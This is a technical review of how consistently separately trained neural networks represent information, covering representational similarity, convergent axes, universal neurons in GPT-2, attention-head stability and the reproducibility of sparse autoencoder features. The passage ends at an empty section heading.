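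For each layer, the researchers recorded each network's activations for 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. They measured the distance between the activation patterns of every pair of images, which gives 499,500 distances per network. Their main distance measure was one minus the correlation between the two patterns. They then correlated one network's list of distances with another's and squared the result. They call this squared correlation representational consistency and averaged it over the 45 pairs of networks.

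Consistency was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in a second design, All-CNN-7. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and recovered to 84% in the last layer before the output. For comparison, Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same categories. Changing the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as changing all the training images.

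Rotated axes can't explain most of this inconsistency, because a rotation leaves the straight-line distances between activation patterns unchanged. Correlation distance is a slight exception, since it subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes. When Mehrer and colleagues corrected for this, consistency rose only a little. The choice of distance had a larger effect. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 44% with correlation distance and 74% with straight-line distance, which also reflects how strongly each image activates the layer. Consistency declined with depth under every distance they tried, so the decline is more dependable than any single percentage.

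The networks differed mostly in how they placed individual images within a category. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activation patterns of each category to find its centre, then compared the distances between the ten centres. These distances agreed at 88% between networks in the final layer, twice the figure for individual images. The centres of randomly chosen groups of images agreed less, so averaging alone did not produce the agreement.

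This fits the training objective, which requires a classifier to separate cats from trucks but barely depends on which cats lie close to which other cats. Layers that separated the categories more cleanly were less consistent between seeds, with a correlation of −0.92 across the layers of All-CNN-C.

Dropout made the networks more alike. The researchers trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates. At a rate of 60%, final-layer consistency rose from 44% to 64.7%. It reached 67.8% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged the distances over ten samples. Dropout packed each category more tightly around its centre, and the centres were already consistent. At a rate of 80%, the centres became less consistent and overall consistency fell.

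Consistency between networks was high after the first pass through the data, declined as accuracy improved, and levelled off after about 50 of the 350 passes. From then on, each network stayed close to its own earlier arrangement and did not drift towards the others. The researchers conclude that training on the task increases individual differences. This effect may be specific to classification, where learning involves discarding distinctions within a category.

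### Arbitrary or convergent axes

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, state two rival hypotheses about the axes within a shared subspace. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, networks learn similar subspaces, but the directions of the units within them are accidental. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, individual units in different networks also come to respond similarly.

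The axes might be arbitrary because the next layer begins with a weighted sum. Rotating a layer's activations and applying the reverse rotation to the next layer's weights leaves that sum unchanged. But functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, so their effect depends on the axes. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). After a rotation like the one between Net1 and Net2, the same pair is (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back can't restore (1, 0). Khosla and Williams suggest that this could make some axes more useful to a network than others.

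A measure of axis alignment must ignore the order of the units but change when the axes rotate. One-to-one matching does this only for layers of equal size. Semi-matching handles unequal sizes, but two unrelated layers X and Y can both match a third layer Z perfectly if Z contains copies of all their units.

Khosla and Williams solved this with soft matching. Picture each of the Nₓ units in one network as a warehouse holding 1/Nₓ of the goods, and each of the N_y units in the other as a warehouse that needs 1/N_y of them. A unit may split its goods among several receivers. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from unit i to unit j and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, the score is the largest possible value of

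Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

In the example with Z, soft matching gives X and Y a score of 0.5 each. For layers of equal size, it gives the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching, which Li and colleagues also reported.

Khosla and Williams applied the score to ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They applied a random rotation to one network in steps, from no rotation to the full amount, and computed the score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer, whereas it should have stayed level if the axes were arbitrary. The same happened between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different image datasets. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes across vision networks with different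 architectures and learning objectives, and also between people's brains. Axes are privileged in this sense if they agree across networks more closely than randomly rotated axes would.

Random rotation is one of the baselines missing in 2015, and the drop in the score under rotation measures how much the axes contribute to it. The result is compatible with the higher scores Brown and colleagues found for untrained networks, because training can make networks less alike overall and still leave their axes better aligned than chance.

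### Axes in language models

Language models are a harder test because much of their information sits in the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. No function acts on these numbers one at a time, so the argument from ReLU gives no reason to expect the stream's axes to agree across seeds.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the residual stream in 12 models from six families. They fed 627 ordinary sentences to each model and averaged the activations over each sentence. For every unit in one model, they found the unit in another that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. They chose these partners on 60% of the sentences and scored them on a separate 20%. They then repeated the matching after random rotations of one model's axes, and again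 after a rotation that an optimiser had trained to give the highest possible score.

For Pythia-160M paired with the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap was small (0.021, 95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) but positive in all 12 pairs. The original axes also matched human brain responses to sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random ones did. But the best rotation outperformed the original axes for every model on every target, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical.

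One of the pairs was two Pythia-160M models that differed only in seed. They scored 0.30 with their original axes, the highest of any pair, and random rotation reduced this by about as much as it did for the other pairs. In a separate analysis of seed pairs at five Pythia sizes, rotation reduced the score by 0.009 to 0.017 at the end of training, which would put the 160M pair's rotated score at 0.28 or 0.29.

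So nearly all of the 0.30 correlation remains when the axes are random. It comes from what the two models share as a whole and from picking the best of many candidates. Agreement between the axes adds only one or two hundredths. A correlation of 0.30 is also low, since the partner accounts for only 9% of a unit's variation. The axes in vision networks seem much less arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes came much closer to the best rotation in the work of Khosla and colleagues.

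The axes become privileged mostly through training. Between untrained Pythia models of the same size, the gap averaged 0.003, which was not statistically significant. It grew during training at all five sizes, with the largest increase after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. The matching score itself, however, peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 in all but the smallest model, then dropped and partly recovered.

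De Varda and colleagues also compared the distances between sentences, as Mehrer and colleagues had done for images. In the 160M and 410M models, these distances became more similar between the two seeds as training went on, whereas in the image classifiers they had become less similar. In the smallest models, the similarity rose early and then fell.

The axes may come from Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Another possible source is the model's feed-forward layers, which apply a function to each unit. If a few of those units supply most of the input to one coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate may behave like them. De Varda and colleagues did not test either explanation.

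### What identifiability theory promises

All these comparisons are of particular networks. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, asked instead when theory guarantees that separate runs will agree. Let f_θ be the function that takes an input to its activations in some layer, for a network with weights θ. Consider all the weight settings that achieve the lowest possible average loss (the error that training reduces) over the whole distribution of data. The layer is statistically ε-nearly identifiable if, for any two such settings θ and θ′, some simple transformation h satisfies

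‖f_θ − h ∘ f_θ′‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the largest distance, over essentially all inputs, between one network's activations and the other's transformed activations. Nelson and colleagues distinguish this from structural identifiability, which requires the layer to recover the real factors that generated the data. Two runs could agree perfectly with each other without either recovering those factors.

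Their first theorem covers layers in the middle of a network. It assumes that all the ideal networks give the same outputs. It also assumes that the part of the network after the layer roughly preserves small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. Any two ideal networks then agree at that layer up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with a leftover error of

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

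where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. The idea is easiest to see when L = 0. The later layers then preserve distances exactly, so the distances in the middle layer must equal those in the output. The outputs are the same in both networks, so the distances in their middle layers are the same too, and two sets of points with identical distances can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. A distortion of 1% already gives an error of 0.14cΔ, and one of 10% gives 0.46cΔ.

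The condition on distances matters because networks with the same output can have different internal distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressed layer can be stretched in any direction without changing the output, as long as the reconstruction step undoes the stretch. Shi and colleagues proved that the training procedure determines which of these versions a run reaches, and therefore whether the distances agree between runs.

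Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA). They first rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, then use ICA to find the axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. ICA often does this by choosing axes whose values are distributed least like a bell curve, because mixing independent quantities usually makes them more bell-shaped. A single die is equally likely to show any number from one to six, but the sum of two dice is most often seven. If two networks differ only by a rotation, ICA picks out the same axes in both, up to their order and sign. Nelson and colleagues proved that a small initial error ε stays small, at Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′. The procedure can't work if the activations form a perfectly round bell-shaped cloud, because such a cloud looks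 the same from every angle. The axes it finds also may not match the network's own units, so the theorem doesn't imply that individual units recur.

These guarantees apply to ideal minimisers, which real runs don't produce. Training uses a finite set of examples and stops at weights that are good but not optimal, so two runs give somewhat different outputs, which violates the first assumption. Being close to the ideal may not be enough either. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two language models can predict nearly the same next-word probabilities, by a standard measure, and still differ in their last-layer representations. They leave finite data and imperfect training to future work, and they acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to check. That condition looks especially doubtful for classifiers, whose later layers pull images of the same category together.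 Mehrer and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds disagree on the distances between such images.

Nelson and colleagues therefore also measured how well pairs of real networks align. The figures below are average errors after the best transformation of each kind, as a fraction of the full width of the activation cloud.

| Pair of networks | Reordering only | Rotation | Any linear map | ICA |
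|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA achieved 25% of the improvement that rotation offers over reordering for Pythia and 40% for ResNet-18, without fitting a rotation between the two networks. In the other columns, allowing a rotation removes about a third of the error that remains after reordering for the Pythia pair, so part of the mismatch between units is only a difference of axes. But even the best linear map leaves 60% of that error for Pythia and 46% for ResNet-18, which no choice of axes can explain.

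## Neurons that reappear in separately trained language models

Comparing whole layers can show that two networks hold much the same information, but not what that information is about. Another approach is to work out what one unit responds to and then look for a similar unit in other networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used this approach to argue that analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. They call this the universality hypothesis. (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.)

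Olah and colleagues give two examples from image classifiers. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, as when a bird in sharp focus sits against a blurred background. The researchers found both kinds in four architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in one layer of InceptionV1. They found similar individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network whose weights they analysed, the detectors had similar connections, combining a group of fine-texture units on one side with a group of smooth-area units on the other.

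Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of the seed, because the networks differ in architecture and a few differ in training images. Olah and colleagues come closest to a seed comparison when they remark that the detectors formed repeatedly in ordinary convolutional networks trained from scratch, but they give no counts. Recurring across architectures is a harder test than recurring across seeds, but the researchers were looking for two features they already knew, so their search doesn't show what share of a network's features recur. They describe their evidence as anecdotal.

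### A search through five GPT-2 models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues measured that share for the neurons of language models. They used copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 that the research centre Stanford CRFM (2021) trained from five random seeds at each of two sizes, Small and Medium. The neurons are the units of the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. GPT2-medium has 24 feed-forward layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total.

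Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of varied text. They correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in models b, c, d and e, whatever its layer, which made nearly 10 billion correlations for each pair of models. They didn't need to store the activations, because the correlation formula requires only running totals of the values, their squares and their products.

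As in the semi-matching of 2015, several neurons can share a partner. The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well by luck, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random numbers, which approximately rotates the layer's axes, and then found the best match among the resulting mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is

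ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ ( maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ )

where the sum runs over the four comparison models m, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with mixture j. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its best mixtures average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.6, so it counts as universal. Another neuron with equally close matches but a baseline of 0.45 has an excess of only 0.4 and doesn't count, because almost any axes would have given it a fairly good match. Subtracting the baseline makes the test stricter than the 2015 threshold of 0.5, which had no baseline.

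| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The 1.27% for GPT2-medium is 1,253 divided by 98,304. Gurnee and colleagues give 1.23% in their text, which would be about 1,209 neurons, and their June 2024 journal version repeats both the count of 1,253 and the 1.23%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion. The choice of threshold matters much more, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines it.

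They were surprised by the higher share of universal neurons in GPT2-small and suggested that such neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has a low share despite having exactly as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small. Those two models differ in training text and use of dropout, but GPT2-medium matches GPT2-small in both and still has a low share.

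With five models, Gurnee and colleagues could also check whether a neuron that recurs in one run recurs in the others, which the 2015 study had not established. For each neuron, they compared its best correlation in the most similar model with its best correlation in the least similar one. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones, so most neurons match about equally well or equally badly in all four comparison models. A minority could still recur in only some runs, because the overall average allows up to a tenth of neurons to have a gap of 0.5 if the others have almost none.

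### What the recurring neurons respond to

Two neurons can correlate without representing the same thing. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur, which would correlate with a detector for dogs' bodies. It therefore helps to know what the universal neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit", and calculates how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

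1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(no) + β σ²(yes) ] / σ²

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the label "yes", σ²(yes) and σ²(no) are the variances of the neuron's activation within each group, and σ² is its overall variance. A score of 1 means the label completely determines the activation. Most of the universal neurons the researchers could interpret belong to a few families.

| Family | Example of what a neuron responds to | Main location |
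|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or fragment, such as "an" | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | As for unigram neurons |
| Previous token | A comma in the token before | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
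| Semantic | Medical writing, or places in Japan | Not specified |

Many of these properties are surface features of the text. Every run learns to predict the same tokens, so it isn't very surprising that neurons for particular words or letters appear in several runs. The semantic neurons are better evidence that more abstract features can also recur across runs.

The families also contain many near-duplicates. Eighteen of the 26 letters have at least one universal alphabet neuron, and some have several. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. There are therefore fewer distinct recurring features than universal neurons. Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. Their errors may also be partly independent, in which case they would average out.

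Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, which suggests that they are useful, because training penalised large weights. They also have a larger negative bias, which usually brings the weighted sum of their inputs below zero, so they rarely activate.

The distribution of these sums has high skew, meaning it is lopsided, and high kurtosis, meaning rare extreme values account for much of the variation. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A quantity that is 1 for one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a neuron representing a single specific feature should have similarly high skew and kurtosis. Non-universal neurons usually have skew and kurtosis close to those of a bell curve.

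Some of this contrast may come from the measure. A random mixture of many neurons is unlikely to correlate strongly with a neuron that is inactive nearly all the time and occasionally spikes, so such neurons probably have low baselines and can more easily reach an excess correlation of 0.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that has very large weights but hardly favours any token over another. It mostly changes how confident the model is, by affecting a final step that rescales all the scores. They found a similar neuron in GPT2-small, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues tested this mechanism in only one model of each size, so they did not show that these neurons recur across seeds.

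### When universal neurons emerge and what removing them does

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five GPT-2 Small models through training. They used 5 million tokens of text to examine the models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each of three thresholds for excess correlation.

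| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The figures for the 0.5 threshold are not directly comparable with the 4.16% for GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four models before applying the threshold, whereas Nandan and colleagues applied it to one pair of models at a time and then averaged the percentages. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share of universal neurons by nearly four fifths, so a figure such as "about 5% of neurons are universal" depends mostly on the threshold. The upward trend appears at all three thresholds.

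The share of universal neurons had already reached 83% of its later value at the first checkpoint, so most of the growth happened in the first quarter of training. Without earlier measurements, the study doesn't show when in that quarter it happened. Stanford CRFM released more than 600 checkpoints for each run, which makes a finer study possible.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early-middle layers. This is evidence that training does not keep reassigning the shared features to new neurons.

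To test whether the models use these neurons, Nandan and colleagues set the neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and increased the loss. The effect was much larger in the first layer than in any other. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect.

The comparison with non-universal neurons is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. A language model is unlikely to lose that many neurons and barely change, so the comparison group was probably much smaller, but they don't give its size. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so a fairer comparison would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similarly large weights. The experiment shows that the models depend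 on their universal neurons, but not how much more important they are than the rest.

### Different features or spread-out features

If about 99% of the neurons in GPT2-medium have no close counterpart, the models may have learned mostly different features, or they may have learned mostly the same features but spread each one over many neurons in a way that depends on the seed.

Olah and colleagues found an example of a feature spread across several neurons, which they call superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as few features are active at once.

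Superposition could easily produce a low share of universal neurons. A neuron that mixes four unrelated features in equal shares, like the rotated units described earlier, correlates at only 0.5 with a neuron that detects just one of them, and subtracting even a tiny baseline puts it below the threshold. Two such neurons that share one feature correlate at 0.25. Two models could therefore learn exactly the same features and have hardly any universal neurons.

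The activations of non-universal neurons fit this explanation, because mixing features makes activations more bell-shaped. But mixing features found in no other run would have the same effect. The statistics suggest that these neurons mix several features, but they don't show whether other runs learn the same features.

Excess correlation can't settle the question either. The rotated baseline captures agreement that does not depend on the axes, and shared features spread over many neurons would contribute to that agreement. Subtracting the baseline is the right way to find individual neurons that recur, but it removes some of the evidence for other kinds of shared features.

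The whole-layer comparison of two Pythia-160M seeds by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues gives some support to both explanations. Rotation removed part of the mismatch between units, so that part comes from different axes, but most of the mismatch remained even under the best linear map. If every feature in one run were also present in the other as a weighted sum of units, a linear map should have done much better. The remaining error could come from features that only one run learned, or from features that both learned but represent in ways that no linear map can relate.

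The comparison measures variation rather than counting features, so a few very active features can dominate it. The result therefore doesn't show whether two runs share most of their features or only a minority. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They proposed repeating the comparison with a learned dictionary of features, to try to separate the features mixed together in individual neurons before looking for matches.

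### Attention heads and larger structures

Runs can also resemble each other in their overall organisation, even if most of their individual neurons don't recur. Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of neurons of each type varied across layers in the same pattern in all five seeds of GPT2-medium. In the second half of the model, a growing number of neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the end, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower the probability of such a set.

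Attention heads behave similarly. Trott found that in the smallest Pythia model, Pythia-14M, the heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. Their timing varied much less. Trott tracked the strongest attention to the previous token throughout each training run, and the resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size. Curves from models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. These measurements show where the heads attend but not how the model uses them.

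*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares the development of four small language models that differed in their starting weights and data order. Each had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward layers. For each head, the researchers checked whether small weight changes that made the model worse overall also made a particular token harder to predict. If so, the head probably helps to predict that token. This gave every token, in its context, a list of 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers drew a two-dimensional map that placed tokens with similar lists close together.

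Induction means completing a repeated phrase, such as predicting "cat" after "the" when "the cat" has already appeared in the text. Different heads performed induction in different seeds, but the four maps looked very similar and developed in similar ways. Word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces tended to occupy the same regions, and the tokens that complete a repeated phrase separated from the rest as the induction heads formed.

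The researchers judged this similarity largely by eye. All the maps are long and thin, but this is weak evidence of shared structure, because a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation between tokens in the main model, and almost any map of such data would have that shape. The matching positions of the token types are stronger evidence.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between heads on a larger scale. They trained 26 varieties of GPT-like model, using 50 seeds for each variety with two, four or eight layers and five for each with 12 layers. They matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns had the highest cosine similarity on a fixed set of prompts. They defined a head's stability as this similarity averaged over runs. In one eight-layer model, average stability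 was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle.

These figures need a baseline too. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so every head agrees there, and this automatic agreement raises measured stability more in short prompts. It may partly explain why stability fell as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They also found that heads in the same layer resemble one another more in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. A head that resembles others in its layer has several potential matches in another run, which probably exaggerates the stability of the early and late layers.

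Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. However, they measured the residual stream's stability with a method unaffected by rotation, so its scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads.

Bali and colleagues also made the heads more stable by replacing the training algorithm Adam with AdamW, a variant that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, while prediction error hardly changed. Researchers can therefore reduce at least some of the disagreement between seeds by changing how they train the models.

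## Why sparse autoencoders find different features in the same network

The learned dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues recommended usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network trained on the activations of a finished model. The SAE learns to represent each activation pattern as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary.

Comparing networks by their SAE latents works only if retraining an SAE on the same network produces the same latents, and often it doesn't. In most of the experiments below, researchers keep the model fixed and retrain only the SAE from a new seed. Because both SAEs are trained on the same network, a latent that appears in only one of them is not evidence that two networks learned different features.

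### How an SAE works

Let h be the model's activations at one place for one token, a list of d numbers. The SAE encodes h as a longer list z, with one entry per latent, and then decodes z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which activation patterns switch the latent on and how strongly. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Decoder vectors usually have length 1. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to minimise

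‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an optional penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. A ReLU SAE uses ReLU for σ and penalizes the total size of the entries, like the L1 penalty in the 2015 experiments. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, it uses 0.4% of its dictionary for each token. Without a sparsity penalty or limit, one could rotate the dictionary's directions without increasing the loss, just as one can rotate the axes of a subspace.

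Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that SAEs would list every feature in a model. Such a list might let researchers check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie. For this to work, a single correct list must exist and SAEs must be able to find it.

### Shared and orphan latents

To test this, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They then matched the two SAEs' latents one to one, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. Because both SAEs were trained on the same model, their vectors lie in the same space and can be compared directly using cosine similarity.

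Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They call the others orphans. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is a stricter threshold than it may sound, because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even the best of 32,768 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.15. The cosines of the matched pairs also formed two clusters, one high and one low, so the threshold is less arbitrary here than it was for neurons.

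An orphan in one comparison might have a match in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being an orphan in each comparison, only about 1% would have remained orphans in all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The best-fitting curve for the share of orphans levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain orphans even if more SAEs were trained.

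Many orphans, the latents with no close match in the second SAE, are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted where the latent activates. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the second SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the two have an average cosine similarity of 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a single SAE still misses some features that a person would recognise.

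On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. In tests on Pythia-160M, enlarging the dictionary or raising k reduced the overlap, and training for longer increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% agreement.

### How often each latent reappears

Nine SAEs give only a rough idea of how likely a particular latent is to recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They used the same data in the same order each time. For latent i of one SAE, they estimated the reappearance probability

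p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing a match for latent i) / 95

where a match is any latent whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of latent i. The distribution has two peaks. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average was about 0.75.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. At these settings, they report that 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The overall average of 0.75 implies that the remaining 38% have an average probability of about 0.6, so the latents do not split cleanly into two groups.

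Unstable latents tend to respond to the spelling of words. Typical examples detect "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word, while one stable latent detects "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Spelling features are not always unstable, though, since many universal neurons respond to single letters or words.

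A convincing explanation doesn't show that a latent will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents in these SAEs were stable, but many received high-scoring explanations.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers masked some of each by setting their entries in z to zero. Unstable latents activate less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and usually less strongly, so they masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking unstable latents still made little difference to explained variance, the share of the variation in h that the SAE reproduces, while masking stable ones reduced it much more. When the researchers fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, its prediction error followed the same pattern.

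Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reached a compatible result by comparing whole dictionaries from different seeds, weighting each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation. In their larger SAEs, the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that unstable latents occupy the same region in different SAEs, but that each SAE divides it up differently. They found that the decoder vectors of unstable latents effectively fill about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The main directions spanned by the unstable vectors in one SAE also approximated the unstable vectors in the others well.

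This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length. The match between SAEs also held for smaller numbers of leading directions, which is stronger evidence.

### Why 42% and 0.75 are not directly comparable

The average of 0.75 and the earlier 42% are the same kind of quantity, because the average reappearance probability equals the average share of latents that have a match in one other SAE. The number of SAEs in each study therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the studies differ in several other ways, so 0.75 isn't necessarily a correction of 42%.

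| | 42% | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward layer | Residual stream at layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors that must agree | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Can two latents share a partner? | No | Yes |

The matching method, in the last row, hardly matters. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched latents stayed almost the same, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two methods. The encoder requirement and the differences in models, dictionaries and training could still explain the gap in agreement. Some of these work in opposite directions, since the smaller dictionary should have raised agreement on GPT-2 and the longer training should have raised it on Pythia. The two studies don't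 show how much each difference contributed.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization (2026)*, which tests a penalty on the SAE's weights as a remedy, defines three more measures. The first is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart. The second is the share of latents whose similarity to a counterpart is above 0.7. The third and strictest also requires the encoder vectors to agree.

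*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues for making consistency a standard test of SAEs, reports an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models after matching latents one-to-one. This doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the usual threshold.

At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents. It counted two latents as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. That rule isn't much stricter than one-to-one matching, so differences in how the SAEs were built and trained probably explain most of the gap.

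### When agreement is high

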